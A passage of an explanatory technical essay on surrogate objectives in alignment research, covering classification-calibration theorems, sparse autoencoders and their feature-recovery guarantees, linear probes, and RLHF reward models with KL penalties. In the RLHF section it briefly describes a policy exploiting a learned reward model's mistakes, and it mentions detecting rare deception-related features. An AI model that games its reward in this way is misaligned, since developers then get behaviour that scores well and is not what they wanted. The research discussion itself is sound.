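# Tractable surrogate objectives in AI alignment, and whether their justifying conditions hold in deep networks

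## What is a surrogate objective, and what does a theorem about one promise?

In machine learning, a surrogate objective is a quantity that a method optimises because the target objective, which is what its designers want, is too hard to optimise directly. Useful surrogates are differentiable, so an algorithm can follow their slope downhill. The best-behaved are also convex, so any point where the slope is zero is a global minimum. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, depends heavily on surrogates. Researchers nearly always optimise one when they try to find out what a language model represents or train it on human judgements. Many of these surrogates come with a theorem that links success on the surrogate to success on the target. Each theorem has justifying conditions, and proving the theorem does not show whether deep neural networks satisfy them.

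### Counting errors

Classification is the textbook case. A classifier gives each input x a score h(x) and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The goal is a low error rate, which is easy to measure but hard to minimise, because a small change in the classifier's parameters usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Cleverer search methods do not solve this in general. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a linear classifier that does slightly better than chance is NP-hard, even when a very simple rule ("all of these attributes are present") fits the data almost perfectly. No efficient algorithm can therefore always find such a classifier unless P = NP.

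Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother loss, usually the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·h(x))), where the label y is +1 or −1. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct score, about 0.69 for a score of zero, and roughly the size of the score for a badly wrong one, so a score of 10 on the wrong side gives a loss of about 10.

Does a low logistic loss bring a low error rate? Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, gave the classical answer. Call a classifier's excess error the gap between its error rate and the lowest rate that any function at all could reach, and define its excess loss in the same way. Then, for every classifier and every distribution of data,

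ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss,

where ψ is a function that depends only on the choice of loss. For a suitable loss, ψ is zero only at zero, so driving the excess loss to zero forces the excess error to zero as well. For a convex loss, suitability comes down to one check: the loss must have a slope at a score of zero, and the slope must be negative. The logistic loss passes. So does the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), for which ψ(θ) = θ: a classifier within 0.01 of the best possible hinge loss is within one percentage point of the best possible error rate. With the square of the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ², and the same 0.01 guarantees only ten points.

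The check excludes some reasonable-looking losses. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that is strictly convex and decreasing, with a kink at zero. When the probability of a positive label is between one third and two thirds, the score that minimizes the expected loss is zero, so the score doesn't indicate which label is more likely.

The theorem is limited by its assumption that the classifier can be any measurable function, which in practice means any function anyone could write down. Bartlett and colleagues chose this assumption to separate the effect of swapping one loss for another from the errors that come from a finite sample and a limited set of functions. Real models can represent only a limited set. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) states that this kind of guarantee gives no information about such a set, and Mohri and Zhong (2026) make the same criticism for neural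 networks in *Mind the Gap*.

### A function class that is too small

The link between surrogate and target can fail even with one parameter. Let the scorer be h(x) = wx, and let every label be positive. Suppose 60% of the data is at x = 1 and 40% is at x = −10. Any positive w misclassifies the 40% at x = −10, and any negative w misclassifies the 60% at x = 1, so a positive w is better on the target.

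The average logistic loss is 0.6·log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.4·log(1 + e^(10w)). Its slope at w = 0 is +1.7, so the loss falls as w turns negative, and it reaches its minimum of 0.53 near w = −0.24. At w = +0.24 it is 1.34, and at w = 1 it is 4.19. The far group sits ten times further out, so its scores move ten times as much for the same change in w, and the loss on a wrong score grows roughly in proportion to the score's size. At the minimum, the classifier gets the far 40% right with a comfortable score of 2.4 and the near 60% slightly wrong with a score of −0.24.

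The failure here comes entirely from the function class. The loss passes the slope check, there is no sampling noise, and the loss is convex in w, so gradient descent will find the minimum. The best possible loss over all functions is zero, but this scorer can get no lower than 0.53. The inequality still holds, but for logistic loss an excess of 0.53 guarantees only that the error rate is below about 92%. If the scorer also had a constant term, so that h(x) = wx + b, a large b with w = 0 would get every example right at almost no loss.

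A constant is not always enough. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a worse case, also on a line. Nearly all the points lie very close to zero, with positives just to the right and negatives just to the left, while a few points with the opposite labels lie far out on each side. If those few make up 1% of the data, the best linear rule misclassifies only that 1%. But if the main groups are close enough to zero, the rule that minimises the loss misclassifies the other 99%. This happens with every convex loss that passes the slope check.

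Ben-David and colleagues also found that a margin restores a guarantee. Suppose the inputs are scaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin, and some linear rule classifies all but 1% of them correctly with at least 0.1 to spare. Minimising the hinge loss, with the size of the weights capped to match that margin, then gives an error rate below 11%. No convex loss can improve on that bound by more than a factor of two.

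### A lost guarantee is not a failure

A surrogate can still be useful when the conditions of its theorem fail. Suppose the far group in the h(x) = wx example moves from x = −10 to x = −1. The class is as restricted as before, and no w classifies everything correctly, but the logistic loss now has its minimum at about w = +0.41, which gives 40% errors, the best this class can do. The same condition fails in both versions but does harm only when the group is at x = −10. The sign of the minimizing w flips when the group passes x = −1.5.

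Long and Servedio (2013) found the same thing experimentally in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*. They generated data with ten classes that a linear rule could separate perfectly, then trained linear scorers with two losses. The loss with the classical guarantee over all functions reached 87.5% accuracy on average, while the Crammer–Singer loss, which provably lacks that guarantee, reached 94.4%. They explained the result with a different theorem, which shows that minimising the Crammer–Singer loss drives errors towards zero if some scorers in the class make no errors and the class allows rescaling of scores. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* shows that, for some losses related to the less accurate one, a better chosen class of scorers can in principle restore the classical guarantee.

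A false condition, then, removes a guarantee and leaves the conclusion open. Somebody still has to measure whether the target suffered.

### The stand-ins that alignment research uses

Two of the surrogates that matter in alignment concern what happens inside a network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". According to a popular hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that a network could in this way represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time.

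If that is right, an activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Finding those directions means minimising L0, the number of non-zero coefficients. L0 has the same defect as the error count, a derivative that is zero almost everywhere (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The traditional replacement is L1, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary and the coefficients together. In its original form, it minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of L1.

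A linear probe is simpler. Researchers collect activations, label each with a property of the input, and fit a linear classifier, often with the logistic loss described above. The fitting problem is convex and takes little compute to solve. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations. Barez and colleagues insist that whether the network uses the property is a separate question, and that answering it requires intervening on the network.

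The other two surrogates are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training a language model on people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method in statistical terms. The method starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and it has three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers it.
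2. Fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores, so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 means 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so only differences in reward are identifiable, that is, determined by the data.
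3. Train the policy, as the language model is now called, to produce responses with high reward. Training subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. This divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over the new policy's own responses.

Liu and colleagues call the learned reward a "surrogate objective". Optimising it without restraint can lead the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) states that the KL penalty is meant to prevent this.

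| Surrogate | Target | What theory promises | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the coefficients | The fewest active features that rebuild an activation | Minimising L1 finds the true sparse coefficients | Activations really are sparse sums of dictionary directions; few are active at once; the directions are not too alike |
| Linear probe | What the network represents, and often what it uses | Training finds the best linear predictor of the property on data of the same kind | The log-odds of the property are linear in the activations; later inputs resemble the training inputs; claims about use need further evidence |
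| Bradley-Terry reward | The quality that people judge | With enough comparisons, the fitted reward matches the true score up to a constant for each prompt | One score lies behind everybody's choices; the noise has the logistic form; the reward model can express the score |
| KL penalty | High true reward, by staying where the learned reward is reliable | A small divergence limits how far the policy's behaviour can move from the reference | Large errors in the reward are rare enough under the reference policy; training applies the penalty that the theorem describes |

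### Where a condition can fail

The conditions in the table fail in three different places, and the remedy depends on which.

If annotators disagree because they want different things, no single score can explain all their preference data, so a larger reward model will not find one.

The problem can also lie in the function class, as with h(x) = wx. The data may be orderly, but no setting of the model's parameters matches it. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Because misspecification is a mismatch between model and data, which one to blame can be a matter of taste, though in the wx case changing the model was clearly the easier fix.

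A theorem about the minimum of a loss is of little use if training stops somewhere else. Bartlett and colleagues get a convex problem when the score is linear in the parameters. In a deep network it is not, so the logistic loss is convex in the score but not in the weights. Training may also minimise a different summary of the loss from the one in the theorem. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) gives an example with two scorers, one that is right about nearly all the data but badly wrong about a rare outlier, and another that is wrong about nearly everything but never by much. The error rate and the average logistic loss are lower for the first scorer, but the worst-case logistic loss is lower for the second.

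### A poor relaxation or a wrong target

In all these failures, the surrogate diverges from the target. A method can also fail because the target itself is wrong, and no theorem about surrogates addresses that problem.

In sparse autoencoders, L1 is a poor relaxation of L0, and L0 itself can be a poor proxy for interpretability. The L1 penalty penalises the size of each coefficient as well as its presence, so it shrinks the coefficients of features that are clearly there. Barez and colleagues describe variants that avoid the shrinkage by capping the number of active entries directly. But suppose that one direction stands for "animal" and another for "dog". A text about dogs should activate both. If the "dog" direction absorbs the "animal" part, one active entry replaces two, so the L0 count falls, but "animal" no longer activates on dogs. Minimising L0 exactly would favour this outcome. *Open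 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites this kind of absorption as a reason to think that sparsity, pushed hard enough, stops being a good proxy for interpretability.

Learning from human feedback can fail in the same two ways. A textbook with the same title as Liu and colleagues' survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says that nobody can write down human preferences as a clear loss function, which makes the comparisons a "proxy signal". A reward model that predicts annotators' choices badly may improve with more comparisons or a larger network. But if the annotators prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the improved model will predict that preference too.

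## When does minimising the L1 norm find the true sparse features?

The theory behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is simplest when the dictionary of directions is already known. These directions, called atoms, are the columns of a matrix D, and an activation vector x is a weighted sum of them, x = Dz. The vector z, called the code of x, has one coefficient per atom, and nearly all the coefficients are zero.

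Such a dictionary has more atoms than x has dimensions, so infinitely many codes give the same x. Finding the code z with the fewest non-zero entries (minimising L0 subject to Dz = x) is NP-hard. Minimising L1 under the same constraint is a linear program, so it is convex and standard software solves it quickly. Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, establishes when the two problems have the same answer.

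### With a known dictionary

Suppose every atom has length 1 and no two atoms coincide. If x lies along one atom and has length 5, using that atom alone gives an L1 norm of 5. Any other combination of atoms that sums to x includes steps in different directions, so the lengths of its steps add up to more than 5. Minimising the L1 norm therefore always finds the right atom when only one is active.

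Minimising the L1 norm can miss the sparsest code even when only two atoms are active. One example in three dimensions has five atoms: the three axes, a = (2, 3, 6)/7 and b = (6, 2, 3)/7. The input a − b has a code with two non-zero entries, 1 and −1, whose L1 norm is 2. But a − b is also (−4, 1, 3)/7, so the three axes can reconstruct it with an L1 norm of 8/7, about 1.14. This happens because a and b are too similar. Their cosine is 0.73, so their difference is short, but coding it with a and b still takes two coefficients of size 1.

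All the classical conditions limit how alike the atoms can be. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2k, no input has two different codes with k or fewer non-zero entries. The difference between two such codes would have at most 2k non-zero entries and rebuild the zero vector, which would require a linearly dependent set of at most 2k atoms. The spark condition guarantees only that such a code is the unique sparsest one, and minimising L1 could still miss it.

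Mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. If (2k − 1)μ < 1, the code with k non-zero entries is the sparsest one and minimising L1 finds it. This condition is easy to check but very strict. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active entries on the 768-dimensional activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. Among any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so no dictionary of that size can satisfy the inequality for more than 15 active entries.

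The restricted isometry property (RIP) leaves more room. It requires D to roughly preserve the length of every code with at most s non-zero entries:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

δₛ denotes the smallest δ that works for codes with s non-zero entries. *Decoding by Linear Programming* proves that if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1/4, every code with k non-zero entries has a strictly smaller L1 norm than any other code that produces the same input.

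How many dimensions does that take? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state the classical answer: for m atoms and k active entries, some dictionary in d dimensions allows exact recovery by L1 minimisation, with d of order k log(m/k). The logarithm makes extra atoms cheap. At 40 active entries, going from 4,096 atoms to 131,072 multiplies k log(m/k) by only about 1.75. (Reading the features out linearly is more expensive, with d growing roughly as k².)

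The theorem shows that a good dictionary exists, and random directions usually form one. It doesn't show whether a language model arranges its features that way. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in large models, partly because the features are correlated.

Checking whether a dictionary meets these conditions is also hard. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, prove that computing the spark or the best RIP constants is NP-hard in general, and *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) proves a similar result for certifying RIP. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active entries, there are about 10⁹⁶ combinations to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore test a weaker property, which covers only the combinations that arise when two inputs from the data are taken together.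 They can estimate it from samples, but the result applies only to that data and to the SAE's learned dictionary, which may not be the true one.

### With an unknown dictionary

Interpretability researchers don't have the true dictionary, so they must learn D and all the codes together, which makes the problem non-convex even with L1. Swapping two atoms, along with their coefficients, gives an equally good solution. In a convex problem, the average of the two solutions would be at least as good, but here it is usually bad. Recovering the true features now requires separate guarantees that the true dictionary is the best solution and that training reaches it.

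Theorems of the first kind make assumptions about the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that the true dictionary satisfies the lower half of the RIP inequality, and that every combination of k features occurs in the inputs with widely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can reconstruct every input with shorter codes, and one with fewer atoms needs codes at least twice as long for some inputs. This is a strong form of uniqueness, but real data doesn't meet the second assumption, because no corpus contains all 10⁹⁶ combinations.

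Their second theorem is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and that rebuild the data only approximately. It assumes that, for every pair of features, when one is active the other is absent at least some fixed fraction of the time. It also assumes that the permitted number of active entries matches the true number, and that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss. The learned dictionary then contains close copies of the most common features, those whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features that did not fit. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m, which is 362 for a dictionary of 131,072. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share, so the bound is probably loose.

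In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) quantify how rarely features must occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains any other given feature has to be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. This threshold is 6% for 256 features and 0.4% for 65,536. In their simulation of 256 features in 48 dimensions, the recovery rate dropped sharply as the overlap approached the threshold. Real concepts often overlap far more than this. For example, every text about dogs is also about animals.

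Reaching the true dictionary is the harder part. Wang and colleagues, for instance, prove exact recovery at the global minimum of a modified SAE loss if the encoder can be any function, but they do not show that gradient descent reaches that minimum.

Chen and colleagues analyse the training itself, in what they believe is the first such proof for an SAE. Their theorem requires features of roughly equal frequency and enough randomly initialised neurons that, for each feature, some neuron starts out closer to it than to any other. If each input contains three equally strong features and each neuron activates on 1% of inputs, this takes about a million neurons per feature. Their simulations needed no more than three per feature. In practice, a neuron that has learned a feature removes it from the reconstruction error, so the other neurons learn different features, but the proof removes this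 interaction to keep the mathematics manageable. The need for so many neurons therefore looks like a product of the proof technique. The frequency requirement seems to reflect a real limit of the algorithm, because in simulations the basic version recovered far fewer features once the rarer half appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the rest. The algorithm also controls sparsity through each neuron's bias instead of an L1 penalty, so the theorem does not cover the original kind of SAE.

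### From the theory to an SAE

The original SAE minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with x̂ = Dz + b and z = ReLU(Wx + c),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and λ sets the price of activity. Training holds every column of D at length 1. Without that rule, as Barez and colleagues point out, it could cut the L1 term by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the atoms to match, with no gain in sparsity.

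This setup computes z differently from the theory. Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE passes each input through an encoder once, which *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes as faster but less precise. The loss in quality is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only when the encoder can compute the best sparse code for every input and training has taught it to do so.

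A ReLU encoder can return coefficients far from the true ones even where the theory guarantees that minimising L1 succeeds. For example, suppose a plane has three atoms, one along each axis and one along the diagonal, and each input contains exactly one of them at any strength. The coherence is 0.71, which satisfies (2k − 1)μ < 1 for k = 1. The encoder's unit for the diagonal atom computes ReLU(w·x + c). To return the right coefficient for diagonal inputs of every strength, it needs c = 0 and w·(0.71, 0.71) = 1, so the two entries of w add up to 1.41. At least one entry is then 0.71 or more, so the unit responds to that axis atom even when the diagonal atom is absent. This error comes from the encoder's function class, since no choice of weights avoids it.

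Nelson and colleagues saw the same problem at scale. They generated data from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs on it from different random starts. With a near-linear encoder, two SAEs agreed on only 49% of active atoms (the number active in both divided by the number active in either). When the researchers replaced the encoders with a standard sparse-coding algorithm and kept the learned dictionaries, agreement rose to 91%. The dictionaries were therefore mostly fine, and the encoders caused most of the disagreement. SAEs with a five-step encoder reached 99.7% agreement, but the improvement did not carry over to activations from real models.

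The other departure is that ReLU makes every coefficient non-negative, while the classical theorems allow either sign. An SAE that needs both signs of a direction has to learn two opposite atoms, d and −d. Their absolute cosine is 1 and they add up to zero, so the coherence condition fails and the spark drops to 2. This particular failure is mostly harmless with an L1 objective, because non-negative codes over a dictionary of opposite pairs are equivalent to signed codes over half that dictionary, and minimising L1 never activates both members of a pair, since they would cancel. The main drawback is that the pairs use up atoms. In the synthetic tests, SAEs restricted to non-negative codes agreed with each other on just 11% of active atoms, but Nelson and colleagues had generated that data with negative coefficients. The restriction is an advantage if real features point one way only, which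 Chen and colleagues assume on the grounds that the opposite of a concept is usually a different concept.

### Shrinkage

The recovery theorems require the code to rebuild x exactly. The SAE loss instead trades reconstruction error against L1, and that biases the coefficients. Take one atom and an input that contains it at strength x = 1, with λ = 0.4. The loss is

(1 − z)² + 0.4|z|.

For a feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.4|z| has slope −2(1 − z) + 0.4 when z is positive, so its minimum is at z = 0.8 instead of the correct value of 1. For any positive strength x, the minimum is at x − 0.2, or at zero if x is below 0.2, which removes the feature entirely. A feature at strength 5 therefore loses 4% of its size, while one at strength 1 loses 20%.

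The L1 relaxation causes this shrinkage. If the penalty were instead 0.4 for any nonzero coefficient, regardless of size, the best coefficient at x = 1 would be exactly 1. Shrinkage is a fairly mild fault here, because the right atom is still active and adding 0.2 to its coefficient would correct it.

### Merging and absorption

Now suppose that feature B occurs only with feature A, as "dog" occurs only with "animal", and that their directions are orthogonal unit vectors. An alternative to the true dictionary, {A, B}, replaces B with the merged atom (A + B)/√2, which also has length 1.

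| Input | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, at strength 1 | 1 active, L1 = 1 | 1 active, L1 = 1 |
| A and B, both at strength 1 | 2 active, L1 = 2 | 1 active, L1 = 1.41 |
| A at 1, B at 0.5 | 2 active, L1 = 1.5 | 2 active, L1 = 1.21 |
| A at 0.5, B at 1 | 2 active, L1 = 1.5 | no exact non-negative code |

If A and B always have equal strength when they occur together, only the first two rows arise. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the merged one has the lower L1 norm, so more data or a better optimiser would only make training more likely to find the wrong dictionary. The merged dictionary also has the lower L0, so minimising L0 directly would give the same wrong result. This is the feature absorption described earlier, with atom A inactive whenever B is present.

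In the third row, where the strengths vary, the merged dictionary also needs two active entries, so it does not lower L0, but it still lowers L1. The fourth row rules out a full merge if B is sometimes stronger than A, but a B atom that contains a little of A would still lower L1, as long as A's strength never falls below some fixed fraction of B's.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) generalises earlier arguments by Till and by Chanin and colleagues, showing that in any optimal solution of the non-negative L1 problem, no feature turns on only while another is active. A dictionary that contains both "dog" and "labrador" breaks this rule, because "labrador" turns on only while "dog" is active, so there is always a small change to the dictionary that lowers the loss. Dorrell tested 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small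 and found no violations.

Features that occur separately can also merge if the dictionary has spare atoms. An SAE that already has "red" and "triangle" atoms can add a "red triangle" atom, which gives the same reconstruction at a lower L0 (*Tree SAE*, 2026). L1 keeps favouring such merges, because any input that uses two atoms would have a lower L1 norm if it used a single new atom pointing straight at it. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, Dorrell therefore finds an optimal solution with one atom per data point.

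Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They fix the number of active entries instead of charging for coefficient size, and they limit how alike the learned atoms can be. Their starting point is that, for any number t,

z_A·A + z_B·B = (z_A + t·z_B)·A + z_B·(B − t·A).

A negative t moves part of A into the B atom, and t = −1 gives the merged dictionary above, apart from scaling. If B can be much stronger than A, a negative t would sometimes make A's coefficient negative, which is ruled out because the codes must be non-negative. A positive t changes the direction of the B atom, but both atoms still activate on the same inputs as before. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary then recovers which inputs activate the parent and child features, though not the features' exact directions. They also report cases in which a parent feature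 disappears in medium-sized SAEs and returns in larger ones.

### What the newer SAEs repair

Three widely used variants were designed to control sparsity without shrinking the coefficients. A gated SAE computes two numbers for each atom. The first determines whether the atom is active, and the second sets its coefficient. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first. A JumpReLU SAE passes the encoder's value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and returns zero otherwise. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and has no sparsity penalty. In the shrinkage example, each can return 1 instead of 0.8.

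None of them changes the near-linear encoder. In the example with three atoms in a plane, a threshold does not help, because a strong input along an axis gives the diagonal unit a larger value than a weak diagonal input does. Keeping only the largest value works in that example because each input has one active atom, but the problem returns with more active atoms. Nelson and colleagues used this kind of selection in their synthetic tests. The codes also remain non-negative, except in a version of TopK that selects by absolute value.

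Merging also survives in gated and JumpReLU SAEs, which still measure sparsity one input at a time. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to this practice. A JumpReLU SAE that penalises the number of active entries has a lower loss with the merged atom whenever A and B rise and fall together. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated when a penalty of this kind favours a cruder merge, in which a single "fruit" atom replaces the atoms for "apple", "banana" and "pear". When c of these are active, the shared atom avoids c − 1 penalties of size λ but adds a squared error of α² for each of them, so it gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²c/(c − 1). On synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings they tested.

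For TopK, the outcome depends on k. If k = 1 in the example with A and B, only the merged dictionary can rebuild an input that contains both. If k = 2, both dictionaries have zero error, so their losses are equal. Peng and colleagues found that one parent feature lost in smaller SAEs came back when k was raised to the value used in the largest SAEs. Choosing k well requires knowing how many features are active at once, which is one of the things researchers use an SAE to find out.

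## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features of a language model?

Researchers cannot check the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against a language model's true features, because no one has a list of them. But they can make artificial data from features they choose and test whether an SAE recovers them.

### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each input. They gave every SAE 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active entries, so a poor choice of these two settings cannot explain a failure. They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each input, so a single input can use more or fewer than 20 entries. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct its inputs from smaller,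 nested parts of its dictionary.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAEs recovered almost none. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which many researchers would accept as a fairly good reconstruction.

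Some real features occur far more often than others, so in a second version the frequencies ranged from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance therefore did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as each of the others.

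Reconstruction is weak evidence here, as a rough calculation shows. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, so subtracting the component along that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty such steps remove more than 90%. A dictionary with no true features could therefore do better than 71%, given a good enough method for choosing atoms.

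With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that ignores the rest can still reconstruct activations almost as well. For safety work, however, missing the rare features could be serious, because a feature such as "this plan would deceive the user" is presumably rare in ordinary text. The result also fits the theorem by Peng and colleagues described earlier, which guarantees recovery only for the most common features when the dictionary is too small, although here the rare features were missing even with a large enough dictionary.

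The failure is partly due to the data, which is very crowded. With 20 active features out of 3,200, k log(m/k) is about 102. The classical theorem requires some constant multiple of that many dimensions, and the data has only 100, so the guarantee may well not apply. But TopK found nearly all the features in the equal-frequency version, on the same data and with the same kind of near-linear encoder, so crowding alone doesn't prevent recovery. The difference must come from how the other designs enforce sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The L1 relaxation can't be the cause, because none of the four designs uses it.

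Real activations may be less crowded. For the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a language model with 2,304-dimensional activations, the same expression gives about 980, if there are roughly as many true features as atoms. But real features are correlated, while the planted ones were independent. TopK was again the best of the four on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

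### Partly random SAEs

The true features behind real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores on the usual metrics when part of it stays at or near its random starting values. They trained ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions of each. In the "frozen decoder" version, the atoms stay at random directions and training changes only the encoder. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder weights stay random and training changes the atoms and the activation thresholds. In the "soft-frozen" version, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

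The interpretability test uses two copies of a language model. One writes a description of an atom from passages that activate it, and the other uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the atom. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In sparse probing, a classifier detects a concept, such as a positive review, from the single most relevant atom. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72, and the best restricted version scored 0.69.

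The third test is causal editing. An experimenter copies selected coefficients from the activation for "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris", then checks whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

Each of these headline figures comes from whichever restricted SAE did best on that test, so together they overstate how well any single one performs. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed.

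| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing result shows that a high probing score does not prove an SAE found real features, since an SAE with fixed random atoms achieves most of the score of a trained one. Among 73,728 random atoms, some will separate positive from negative reviews by chance. The model's activations also already contain a lot of information, and a random projection preserves some of it.

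Training does improve SAEs. Across both models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between an ordinary SAE and a restricted one. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one atom, and in 20 on causal editing. The abstract's claim that the restricted baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although many of the gaps are small. Korznikov and colleagues are more careful in the conclusion, where they present the findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs.

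The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random, because its atoms have plenty of room to learn. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which caps the cosine with such a feature at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. When the atoms could not move, it was about 0.55. A small amount of learning in the atoms seems to account for most of the editing score. This fits their observation that an SAE gets most of its final reconstruction quality in the first 5% of training, while most of its atoms are still close to where they started.

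In two settings, Llama-3-8B and a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the editing test could hardly have separated good SAEs from bad ones, so the near-tie there is little evidence about SAEs. The test's score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every fact the same. The ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in these settings. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama scored 0.49 even though it had clearly failed to train, since it explained none of the variance and probed at chance level.

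The paper reports less about SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Soft-frozen versions of the newer designs explained as much variance as a fully trained L1 SAE, but this mainly shows how much worse the L1 design is at reconstruction, as one would expect if the penalty shrinks the coefficients.

### Training the same SAE twice

If two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different atoms, at most one of them can have found a unique set of true features. Nelson and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained this way learn the same atoms, and measured a condition that is supposed to guarantee that they do.

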